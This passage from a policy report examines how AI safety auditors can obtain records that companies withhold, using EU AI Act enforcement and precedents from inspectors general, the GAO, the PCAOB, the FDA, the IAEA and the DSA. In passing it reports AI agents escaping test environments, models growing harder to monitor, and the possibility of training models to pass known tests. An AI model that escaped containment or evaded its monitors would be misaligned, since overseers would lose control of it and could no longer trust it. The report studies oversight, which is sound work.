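No law in the table combines all three devices. The EU has a strong compulsory power but relies on someone choosing to report a refusal. Illinois will have a duty to cooperate and a slow report, backed by a small fine.

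### How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. In another set, the Commission asked companies it hasn't named about security and independent outside evaluations.

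This second set matters most for auditors. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, reports that the Commission wanted evidence of what access companies had offered outside evaluators and how they had followed up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. A company that had narrowed an assessment would therefore have had to describe the access it gave, and could be fined for a misleading answer.

That gives the Commission a way to find out about refusals without a notification duty. But it has to ask, and the company could describe the agreed access in its answer and leave out what the evaluator first proposed. The Commission would notice the omission more easily if it put the same questions to the evaluator. Article 91 lets it demand answers only from providers, though, so the evaluator could decline to reply.

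The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The title is slightly misleading. Companies can ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, but according to Mondaq, providers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring a request under Article 91.

In early November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

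Her comments are useful evidence about notification duties in general. Companies were legally required to report incidents and did report some, but the Commission learned of others from newspapers. If only the company had to report refusing an auditor, the Commission might similarly not hear about every refusal. A refusal is at least easier to report than an escaped agent, because both the company and the auditor know it happened.

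The Commission's November questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This overlaps with Apollo's question about whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable. If Apollo can't answer that question, the Commission may have its own reasons to want the same records.

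By December, the Commission was considering formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, it had not yet used Article 92 to compel access to a model.

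More than three months had passed since the first requests. Transluce could have completed its assessment twice in that time, and most of Apollo's four months would have gone. A fine would take longer, because the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. The threat of a demand from the Commission may help an auditor now inside a company more than the demand itself, because a manager who expects the AI Office to ask for the transcripts next spring has less reason to keep them from Apollo this winter.

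That threat is less convincing when the dispute is about a model the company uses only internally. The AI Act has exemptions for research, as Bloomberg notes, and a company might claim one for records from an unreleased model. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission hasn't publicly tested that argument against either company, so it's unclear how far its powers extend to the records Apollo and Transluce care about most.

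### What the UK and US institutes can do

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely on voluntary agreements, so when a developer refuses them access, they can only complain within government or publish what they couldn't check. Any penalty would have to come from another part of government.

Even so, the British institute has sometimes obtained access that the Commission couldn't. In May 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. The British institute had already tested the model. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

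This is the best evidence that goodwill and technical reputation can get an evaluator more access than legal authority that hasn't yet taken effect. It also shows the drawback of relying on them. Anthropic chose which government body tested Mythos, and the Commission's spokesperson avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. An institute that had been refused might be just as reluctant to admit it, for fear of harming its next negotiation.

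Governments could strengthen the institutes without making them regulators, because governments also buy AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with particularly strong requirements for health and defense. A company that refused an institute's request might then lose a contract. This would work only if the company wanted the government's business more than it wanted to keep the record private.

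### Objections to involving a regulator

Companies worry most about leaks. A regulator that held the weights of several companies' models would be a tempting target for spies, and in May the Commission's spokesperson offered no specifics about how it would protect a model it received. The implementing regulation now requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing that expert. Charnock and colleagues suggest further protections used in other industries, including temporary accounts that shut down automatically, supervised document rooms, and audit trails of every file an evaluator opens. Interfaces can also let an evaluator study parts of a model's internals without obtaining its weights.

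One provision of the regulation makes such an audit trail harder to keep. The Commission can require a company to switch off logs that would record how the Commission uses its model. This is sensible, because a company that saw the tests could train its model to pass them. But if something leaked, the company would have fewer records to help trace it. The Commission could keep its own logs and let a third party inspect them after a suspected leak.

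These worries apply to the records themselves. A notice of a refusal needn't contain any of those records, whether it goes to a board or a regulator.

Cost is less of a problem for the largest companies than for others. A company with revenue above $500 million can afford an annual audit, though its engineers may have little time to supervise auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated liaison and using standard terms so that each evaluation doesn't need a new negotiation. Public money is limited too, but for some AI systems the AI Office can recover the full cost of supervision from a company that has broken the rules, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. Articles 91 and 92 contain no similar provision for general-purpose models.

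Companies may also become less open once an auditor's complaint can lead to a fine. Lawyers might insist on attending every interview, and engineers might stop volunteering information. The EU's rules reduce this risk a little. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding anything, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. If the regulator asks questions first and fines only persistent refusal, most honest engineers will probably keep talking to auditors.

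Politics may restrain the Commission more than companies' lawyers do. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. A company might refuse a demand, hoping the Commission would rather avoid a trade dispute. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three AI governance groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged European leaders to use every step of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves.

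The hardest objection to answer is that regulators may not understand what they receive. An official who has a million training transcripts but doesn't know what to search for is no better off than the auditor who was refused them. But the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by Heise, says that the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself. It can also draw on its scientific panel or a standing list of outside experts.

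However, there are few independent experts. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo, METR and Transluce all have current agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the experts who know these models best will often be those whose independence is easiest to question. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented it to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026.

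Brundage and colleagues would rather not rely entirely on governments for this expertise. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could make auditors more competent and more consistent in how they respond to a refusal. But it would have authority only over auditors, so it would have to pass the complaint to a regulator if an AI company refused to release transcripts.

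A refused auditor could make the regulator's job much easier, because it already knows which record it wanted and what it hoped to check. The AI Office could start with one question about one training run instead of a million transcripts. Under the EU's current rules, the AI Office gets that help only if the auditor volunteers it.

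## Whether telling an outside authority produces access

An auditor who reports a refusal to an outside authority hopes to get the missing record while it's still useful. AI safety auditors have barely tried this, but government inspectors, audit regulators, drug inspectors and nuclear inspectors have done it for decades, with very different results. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agreed to hand over disputed documents within days of hearing about a new law, but North Korea never allowed the special inspection that nuclear inspectors requested in 1993.

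Much of the difference between these cases seems to depend on what the authority could do to whoever refused access. A handful of cases can't prove this, and these are well known partly because the refusals lasted long enough to become public fights. Refusals that end after one phone call don't lead to hearings, so reporting a refusal probably works faster in ordinary disputes than these cases suggest.

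### Inspectors general who report to Congress

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, an official who audits and investigates the agency from inside. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to "all records" that relate to the programs they oversee. If someone unreasonably refuses them a record, they must promptly report the refusal to the agency's head. They can report a particularly serious problem in a "seven-day letter", which the agency's head must forward to Congress within a week.

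Inspectors general can't fine anyone for refusing access, and Congress may take a long time to respond. In 2013, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board was withholding documents from the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, who also oversaw the board, citing attorney-client privilege. He sent a seven-day letter about the board that September, and a House committee held a hearing nine months later.

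A longer dispute took place at the Justice Department. Michael Horowitz, then the department's inspector general, testified in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (2015) that it had never questioned his office's right to records before 2010. FBI lawyers then concluded that the office shouldn't receive wiretap recordings, certain consumer credit records, or evidence from grand juries, which meet in secret to decide whether to bring criminal charges. They thought the law might also protect about ten other categories of material.

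The department's leaders set up a procedure to get around the problem. The attorney general or deputy attorney general could release the protected records if they decided the inspector general's review would help them manage the department. They approved every request. But Horowitz usually had to take the matter to senior officials himself, and his staff sometimes waited months. He objected that an inspector who needs permission from the people he inspects isn't independent.

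On August 5, 2014, 47 of the 72 inspectors general in office wrote to Congress about restrictions on access at the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the chemical safety board, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Access to Justice*. Congress responded in December with Section 218 of the Justice Department's annual funding law, which barred the department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access. The section also required him to report any violation within five calendar days to the Appropriations Committees, which control the department's budget.

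The DEA had refused in November to provide unredacted material about its use of subpoenas, and it had failed to produce an email that Inspector General Horowitz requested in October. DOJ OIG's *180 Day Report to Congress on the Impact of Section 218* (2015) describes how the DEA's leaders agreed to produce both within days of Horowitz telling them about the new law.

The FBI didn't give way, and Horowitz reported the bureau to Congress four times in February and March 2015. One report (DOJ OIG, 2015) concerned emails about the government's collection of telephone records. His office had requested them on October 10, 2014, and eventually set a deadline of January 23. Four days after the deadline, the FBI asked for more time but couldn't estimate how much. The legal authority for the telephone program was due to expire in June, so the delay could have made the review useless to Congress.

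In a reply to the Senate, FBI (2015) officials listed what they had produced by the middle of April.

| Report to Congress | Subject of the emails | What the FBI produced |
|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Two cases of alleged retaliation against whistleblowers | 15,416 emails by February 13, without part of one sentence and without the attachments to 109 other emails |
| February 19 | The DEA's subpoenas | 2,513 complete emails on February 27, and 14 with attachments missing or redacted |
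| February 25 | Telephone records | 9,887 emails, then more than 4,500 in March and early April, with about 7,000 still to process |
| March 4 | Security clearances | More than 3,000 emails before the report, and the last 83 on March 20, some of them incomplete |

Thousands of emails arrived within ten days of two of the reports, but the FBI might have sent them even without the reports. In the case about the DEA's subpoenas, the FBI had searched more than 500,000 emails belonging to 22 people, and it finished collecting them ten days before Horowitz complained. The FBI also said that his office's broad search terms had caught irrelevant material, and that in most cases he hadn't told it he needed the missing items. DOJ OIG still didn't have complete records in any of these matters on June 15.

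The DEA and the FBI faced the same law and the same committees but had different reasons for refusing. According to Horowitz's office, the DEA had called some of its emails "sensitive" without giving a legitimate legal basis for withholding them. The FBI had a legal argument, which the department's leaders took seriously enough to ask for a formal opinion. Two agencies are too few to establish a rule, but reporting a refusal plausibly works better when officials are merely reluctant than when their lawyers have told them that granting access may be illegal.

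On July 20, 2015, the Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal questions for the executive branch, issued *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information*. The office concluded that the department could give the inspector general the protected records in most cases but not all. It reasoned that a general right to "all records" doesn't override a specific secrecy law unless Congress clearly says so, and it didn't think Section 218 was clear enough either. Horowitz warned that other agencies might use the same argument, because early research had found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure.

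Officials at the department thought Horowitz was exaggerating the harm. Perkins and Uriarte (2015), testifying for the department, said they knew of no occasion when the inspector general had sought any of the three kinds of protected record and not received it. Horowitz also said he had always got the records in the end, but he objected to waiting months and having to ask for permission. The damage was greater at the Commerce Department, where the inspector general had to abandon an audit because the department's lawyers withheld the records it depended on.

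The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, which became law on December 16, 2016, gives inspectors general timely access to records regardless of any other law, unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. Their regular reports must describe each significant restriction or delay, along with the agency's justification. The Act keeps some exceptions. For example, the Secretary of Energy can withhold certain nuclear secrets on national security grounds but must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days. The inspector general then has 30 days to send Congress a statement about it.

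In November 2017, Horowitz (2017) told a House committee that his office had had no access problems since the Act, although managers at some other agencies were still questioning their inspectors' rights. The question had taken more than six years to settle after the FBI's first objection. The clearer law is the most obvious reason for the change, because it ruled out the exact argument the FBI had been using. Officials in the new administration, which took office a month after the Act passed, might have been more willing to cooperate anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the legal objection disappeared.

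Horowitz's reports don't seem to have frightened the FBI into giving up its position. They may have had more effect on Congress, which received dated examples of what the FBI was withholding and why. An auditor can use reports this way only if lawmakers are interested and the auditor can wait several years.

### A right to sue the vice president's office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can sue an agency that refuses it access to records. Its head, the Comptroller General, first sends the agency a written demand that explains its legal basis. The agency has 20 days to respond, describing the record it is withholding and the reason. If it still doesn't provide the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general and Congress, among others. The Comptroller General can sue 20 days after that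 report, unless the president or the budget director certifies within that time that the record falls under certain exemptions and that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work.

In 2001 the GAO used this procedure against Vice President Dick Cheney, who had led a group that developed the government's energy policy. Members of Congress wanted to know whom the group had met. The GAO asked who had attended the meetings, how the group had chosen these people, what the meetings were for and whether anyone had kept minutes. Cheney refused, arguing that the GAO had no authority to investigate his group and that the request would be unconstitutional even if it did.

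The Comptroller General, David Walker, sent his demand letter on July 18, 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*, the GAO sued on February 22, 2002, Cheney asked the court in May to dismiss the case, and the judge dismissed it on December 9, almost 17 months after the demand letter. The judge ruled that Walker couldn't bring the case because he had suffered no personal injury and neither house of Congress nor any of its committees had issued a subpoena for the records or authorized the suit. The judge didn't decide whether the GAO was entitled to the records.

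GAO (2003) disputed part of this reasoning. The chairs of two full committees and two subcommittees had asked for the investigation on behalf of their committees, and GAO said it wouldn't have sued without a written request from at least one full Senate committee. But after consulting leaders in Congress, it decided on February 7, 2003 not to appeal, and it never got the records. In its report on the energy group that August, GAO explained that the refusal had limited its analysis, much as a financial auditor would explain a scope limitation.

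Who refused probably mattered a great deal. Courts are reluctant to settle disputes between Congress and the White House, and a judge might have treated a refusal by an ordinary agency differently. Congress has since strengthened the GAO's position with a 2017 law that expressly authorizes the GAO to sue for agency records.

The case also shows why a right to sue may be less useful than it sounds. The GAO couldn't have influenced the energy policy even if it had won, because Cheney's group had published its recommendations two months before the demand letter. Lawsuits can establish what an agency must do next time, but they rarely produce a record soon enough to affect the decision that prompted the request.

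### Chinese audit firms and the threat of delisting

The PCAOB sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States and inspects audit firms to check the quality of their audits. For years the Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. A 2013 agreement between the two sides on sharing documents for investigations didn't lead to regular inspections.

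The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on December 18, 2020, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban US trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The ban would apply even if nothing was wrong with the company's accounts.

The penalty put indirect pressure on the Chinese authorities, who were blocking the inspections. It would have fallen on Chinese companies and their investors, so companies such as Alibaba had a strong interest in an agreement. So did the Chinese government, which wanted them to keep raising money abroad. The regulators on both sides signed an agreement on August 26, 2022.

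The PCAOB didn't assume that China would honor the agreement. PCAOB staff, more than 30 of them, spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November testing it. They insisted on three things:

- They alone would choose which audit firms and which audits to inspect.
- They would see complete audit records, with nothing removed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

According to the PCAOB, the team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

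That was almost two years after the Act became law. PCAOB chair Erica Williams credited the Act, and the timing supports her, because years of negotiation without a threat had produced much less. But China had also been making concessions for its own reasons, including a weak economy and falling share prices. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for the Chinese authorities to agree, because future inspections would reach fewer records that the authorities considered sensitive. However, Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems in Chinese and Hong Kong* reports that the first inspections included audits of state-controlled companies.

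The inspectors examined eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. A deficiency was serious if the PCAOB's staff believed the firm hadn't gathered enough suitable evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls.

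*US Regulator Finds Deficiencies in Chinese Audits by KPMG and PwC* (Sun, 2023) reported that the number and type of problems inspectors found were consistent with other first-time inspections around the world. The failure rate of seven in eight therefore doesn't support the conclusion that China had kept inspectors out to hide bad audits. The PCAOB also tends to inspect riskier audits, so the rate doesn't describe the firms' work as a whole. The refusal had probably hidden the sort of mistakes that audit firms make when nobody has inspected them before, though investors still needed to know about them.

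### Drug factories that turn inspectors away

A 2012 US law puts the penalty on the product instead. If the owner or operator of a drug factory delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let the inspectors in, the law treats the drugs made there as "adulterated". This makes them illegal to sell in the United States, even if nothing is wrong with them.

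AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* reports that companies had already been restricting inspectors, seemingly in bad faith. Some delayed entry, particularly when inspectors arrived unannounced, and others withheld particular records. Refusing an inspection was already an offense, but the new rule gave the FDA what AgencyIQ calls a "powerful bargaining tool". Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017, according to an FDA notice.

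The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) describes the conduct that can trigger the penalty:

- **Delaying.** A factory won't agree to a starting date and gives no reasonable explanation, or it leaves the inspector in a conference room without the necessary records or staff.
- **Denying.** Managers actively prevent the inspection, for example by sending the workers home and telling the inspector that the factory isn't making anything that day.
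- **Limiting.** The inspector gets in but can't see part of the process, copy certain records or take samples.
- **Refusing entry or inspection.** This includes passive behavior, such as leaving a door locked or not responding to the FDA.

These categories cover many of the ways AI companies could restrict an auditor. The FDA also accepts restrictions that have a good reason, such as delaying an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile room.

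The law treats the drug as adulterated, but the FDA still has to decide whether to send a warning letter, seize the product or stop it at the border. It has cited the law in warning letters, and it keeps a public list of foreign firms that refused an inspection and whose products border staff can therefore detain. Detention at the border is especially useful because an American court can't easily order a factory in another country to let inspectors in.

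It's hard to know how much access the rule has produced. Warning letters record the refusals it failed to prevent, but there is no count of the times a manager considered keeping an inspector waiting and decided against it because of the penalty. Drugmakers also depend on the FDA to approve their new products, so many would cooperate without the rule. It may mainly affect factories that have no new product awaiting approval, or that have something to hide and hope to get away with a small delay.

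### North Korea and the special inspection of 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. North Korea declared its nuclear material in 1992 under its agreement with the agency, and inspectors found that the declaration didn't match their own measurements. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the discrepancies suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared.

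The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste, which might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had produced. It refused. The agency's director general then used a stronger procedure in the agreement, the special inspection, and reported the refusal step by step as it continued:

1. On February 9, 1993, he formally requested access to the two sites and to additional information.
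2. On February 25, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member countries, called on North Korea to respond positively. It decided that access was "essential and urgent", as the IAEA records.
3. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty behind the agreement.
4. On April 1, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The resolution, in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution Adopted* (1993), notes that there had been no positive response by the end of March.
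5. On May 11, the UN Security Council (1993) called on North Korea to comply. China and Pakistan abstained, and the resolution imposed no sanctions.

The refusal had gone from the director general to the UN Security Council in 91 days, much faster than the Justice Department's dispute or the GAO's lawsuit had moved. The agency still didn't get in, although it had done nearly everything that a good escalation route would require. It had named two sites, recorded its request and promptly told each authority what it couldn't verify.

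North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Talks with the United States were under way by then. In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its main nuclear facilities in exchange for energy supplies and new reactors. IAEA inspectors remained in the country to check the freeze. But at the beginning of 2003, almost ten years after asking for the special inspection, the IAEA reported that it still couldn't verify the 1992 declaration.

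The Security Council could have imposed sanctions only if China, which has a veto, had allowed it. North Korea was also unusually willing to accept isolation, and it may have believed that nuclear weapons were essential to its survival. The access it did give was part of a deal that offered it something in return. That access was for the purposes of the deal and left the original question about plutonium unanswered. An auditor who is refused access could face the same problem if the refusal becomes part of a larger negotiation and the authority trades the auditor's question for some other concession.

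### What AI auditors could copy

The table compares how long the inspectors waited and what the authority could do about a refusal.

| Case | Who could act | Possible consequence | Time to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEA records | Congress's Appropriations Committees | Budget pressure under a new law | Within days of the inspector general citing the law |
| FBI records | The same committees, then the full Congress | Budget pressure, then a clearer law | Weeks or months for most records; more than six years to settle the legal right |
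| Cheney's energy group | A federal court | An order to produce the records | Never |
| Chinese audit firms | The Securities and Exchange Commission | A ban on trading the shares of the firms' clients | Almost two years after the law passed |
| Drug factories | The FDA | The factory's products become illegal to sell | Varies; immediate if the threat works |
| North Korea | The UN Security Council | Sanctions, if no permanent member objected | Never, for the two sites |

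AI auditors could copy the format of the inspectors general's written reports almost unchanged. Horowitz's February 25 report, about two pages long, identified the request, the date, the missed deadline, the FBI's reason and the consequence of further delay. A contract could require such a report without a new law. Apollo's complaint about OpenAI didn't identify a specific refusal, so an official who wanted to help wouldn't have known which record to ask OpenAI for.

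However, the inspectors in these cases all claimed a right based on a law, a treaty or an official agreement. Most AI safety auditors have only a contract with the company. An authority that hears from them can try to persuade the company or use its own powers, as the European Commission could, but the auditor usually has no right that the authority can enforce. Even a strong right may not settle the dispute. Federal lawyers disputed the meaning of "all records" for years, and a company could dispute "relevant material" at least as easily, particularly when the contract gives it broad grounds for withholding records, as Apollo's does.

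A penalty on the product would work fairly well against AI companies, because they depend on selling access to their models. Lawmakers could ban the sale of any model whose developer had unreasonably limited a required safety audit, just as US law bans drugs from a factory that limits an inspection. The regulator would only have to prove that the developer had unreasonably limited the audit, not that the model was dangerous, which is important when the evidence of danger would be in the missing records.

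This would be hard to apply to a model that the company uses only internally, since there are no sales to ban. Drug regulators don't face quite the same problem, because a factory has little reason to make drugs it won't sell. Suppose an AI company spends a year using an unreleased model to write code and refuses to give its auditor the logs. Lawmakers could require the company to produce the logs before releasing any later model that the internal one helped build. That might eventually persuade the company, but the auditor wouldn't see the logs while the internal model was in use, which is when Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks may arise.

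Regulators may also hesitate to use a penalty that hurts many people outside the company. If hospitals and banks rely on a model every day, an official can't remove it from the market without disrupting them, just as the FDA can't block an essential drug without risking a shortage. A company with a widely used model might guess that the regulator won't impose the penalty. The threat would be more credible before a launch, when no one depends on the model yet, or if the rule restricted access for new customers before existing ones.

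The threat of delisting could matter if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. But the US law on foreign companies covers financial audits, so Congress would have to pass a separate law for safety audits. The existing law's three-year timetable wouldn't help a safety auditor either. A company could refuse an auditor who was staying for six weeks, then cooperate with a different one two years later, before the trading ban took effect.

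Most of these procedures are slow, which is a general problem for AI auditors. Suppose Apollo had the GAO's powers, and OpenAI had refused it a set of logs on December 3. If Apollo had sent a formal demand that day, OpenAI could have waited until December 23 to explain the refusal. Apollo could then have reported the refusal immediately but couldn't have sued until the middle of January, and a court could have taken another year. Under a rule like Section 218, an authority would have learned of the refusal by December 8. Early notice didn't guarantee Horowitz the records, but it gave Congress a chance to act while his reviews were still open.

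AI companies can leave a voluntary agreement more easily than North Korea could leave a treaty that required three months' notice. METR's pilot let companies exit silently. Even a short notice period would give an auditor time to explain what it had asked for and officials time to ask questions. But OpenAI couldn't leave the United States or European Union market without losing a large share of its customers, so authorities there have more influence over it than the Security Council had over North Korea. It could still decline to release one disputed model in Europe, much as PetroChina gave up its New York listing but kept its business.

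AI auditors should also be careful about what they infer once a company lets them in. If the first full inspection of a company's training records finds many problems, critics may conclude that the company had been hiding them. The Chinese audits suggest comparing the results with first inspections of other AI companies before accepting that explanation. No such comparison exists yet, so the first auditors to get full access will have trouble distinguishing an unusually careless company from an ordinary one that nobody had inspected before.

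## Which refusals are justified, and who should decide

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers a language model called LLaMA. Someone then put the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the leak as an example of accidental exposure. The paper presents the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The taskforce drew on 39 experts and had Google's support.

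A company can have a good reason to refuse an auditor, but it can also easily cite "security" to withhold a record that is merely embarrassing. Whoever judges the refusal needs to know what each reason covers and what evidence would support it.

| Reason | What it can cover | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Weights, safety filters and ways around them, the company's own defenses | A specific attack that the record would make easier, and why the proposed safeguards wouldn't prevent it |
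| Trade secrets | Training methods, data sources, the design of rewards | Signs that the company restricts the record internally and that rivals don't already know its contents |
| Personal data | Conversations of customers or employees | The number of records affected, and why removing names wouldn't be enough |
| Legal privilege | Confidential exchanges with lawyers | A list giving each document's date, author, recipients and general subject |
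| Technical infeasibility | Records that don't exist, or that the company can't extract in time | An engineer's account of what they tried, and a date by which it might work |

A reason for refusing access often applies to only part of a request. If 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain customers' conversations, privacy might justify withholding or editing those 200, but the auditor should still get the other 9,800.

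The RUSI taskforce's ratings are a useful check on security claims. The taskforce (Hurel and colleagues) rates each type of access as a high, medium or low risk for several kinds of harm, such as theft of the model or tampering with it. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. Permission to change a model's internals is rated the riskiest overall. Asking the model questions and reading the results of earlier tests are among the least risky, although the taskforce still worries that those results could be exposed accidentally. A company that withholds its test results on security grounds therefore needs a stronger justification than one that withholds its model's weights. The taskforce calls its ratings indicative, and some of the attacks it considers are still hypothetical.

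### Objections to an auditor and objections to a record

Suppose an auditor asks to read the code that assigns rewards during training, and the company objects because one of the auditor's staff is about to join a competitor. That may be a good reason to keep the code from that person, but a colleague could read it instead. The company would need a much stronger argument to keep the code from every outsider.

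That argument is difficult to make if many employees can already open the file. A company that trusts 300 engineers with its reward code accepts that any of them might leave for a competitor. Letting a screened auditor read the code on a company computer adds little to the risk. But very few people need a copy of the weights, so a company can reasonably refuse to give one to any auditor, as long as the auditor can still run tests on the model.

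Legal privilege is an exception, since sharing a document with even one trustworthy outsider puts the privilege at risk. The auditor may have to ask for the underlying facts instead. A lawyer's memo about a failed monitor might be privileged, but the monitor's logs usually wouldn't become privileged just because the lawyer had read them.

It therefore helps to ask the company who it would allow to see the record. If the company describes an acceptable person, the two sides can look for one. If it says nobody, no outsider will ever check the claim that depends on the record, and the auditor's conclusion has to reflect that.

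### What happened when X made the decision

The company can decide fastest and knows the record best, but it is judging its own case. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers some evidence of how badly this can go. Under Article 40(12), researchers who study risks to European society can ask a very large platform or search engine for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. The company decides whether they qualify.

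On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million for breaking the Act. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of this to researchers' access. The Commission found that X:

- interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly;
- reviewed applications badly;
- limited how much data researchers could get and for how long;
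- prohibited them by contract from collecting public data themselves.

*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. Many applicants may have been unqualified, but the Commission also rejected X's reasoning. Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act* reports that X turned down researchers who couldn't prove that the data would be useful only for studying systemic risks. The Commission compared this to requiring proof that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake. It also considered a processing time of more than two months an undue delay.

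X's second proposed remedy satisfied the Commission on July 15, 2026. X promised to let eligible researchers collect public data, to speed up its reviews, and to provide free access through its programming interface. Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the new review process is still unclear. He cites a tracker of applications in which X had given no researcher direct access and had sent some applicants repeated rounds of questions.

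Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, got a faster answer from a court. In February 2026, judges in Berlin ordered X to give it access to public data until June 30 so that it could study risks around Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. The cases suggest that a lawsuit can be quick enough to help when researchers have a legal right of their own and act immediately.

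X is probably close to the worst case. An AI company that invites auditors in is unlikely to reject 95% of their requests. But X was withholding data that anyone could already see. An AI company has much stronger grounds for keeping its training records secret, so it could refuse far more requests than X could without looking unreasonable.

### What a board committee can judge

Directors can read a disputed record without releasing it outside the company, which removes most confidentiality objections. They can also weigh whether a safeguard, such as having an engineer supervise the auditor for two weeks, is worth the effort. A committee of directors is therefore a sensible choice when everyone agrees that the reason for refusing access is genuine and disagrees only about whether the company should provide the safeguard.

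The board is less suitable to decide whether a refusal is justified when the auditor suspects that the reason given is a pretext, because the directors share the company's interest in avoiding a scandal. Even if they decide fairly, outsiders have little reason to believe that they did.

### How an outside authority decides under Article 40

Under Article 40(4), a Digital Services Coordinator rather than the platform decides on access to data that isn't public. Each EU country has appointed one of these independent authorities under the Act. Many of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so much of the work falls to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

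Researchers must belong to a research organization, which can include a nonprofit that does scientific research in the public interest. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it, and publish their results for free. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the article itself, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) adds most of the detail. The procedure goes like this:

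1. The researcher applies. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
2. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing the data would significantly weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.
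3. In the same letter, the platform must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be "appropriate and sufficient for the purpose of the request".
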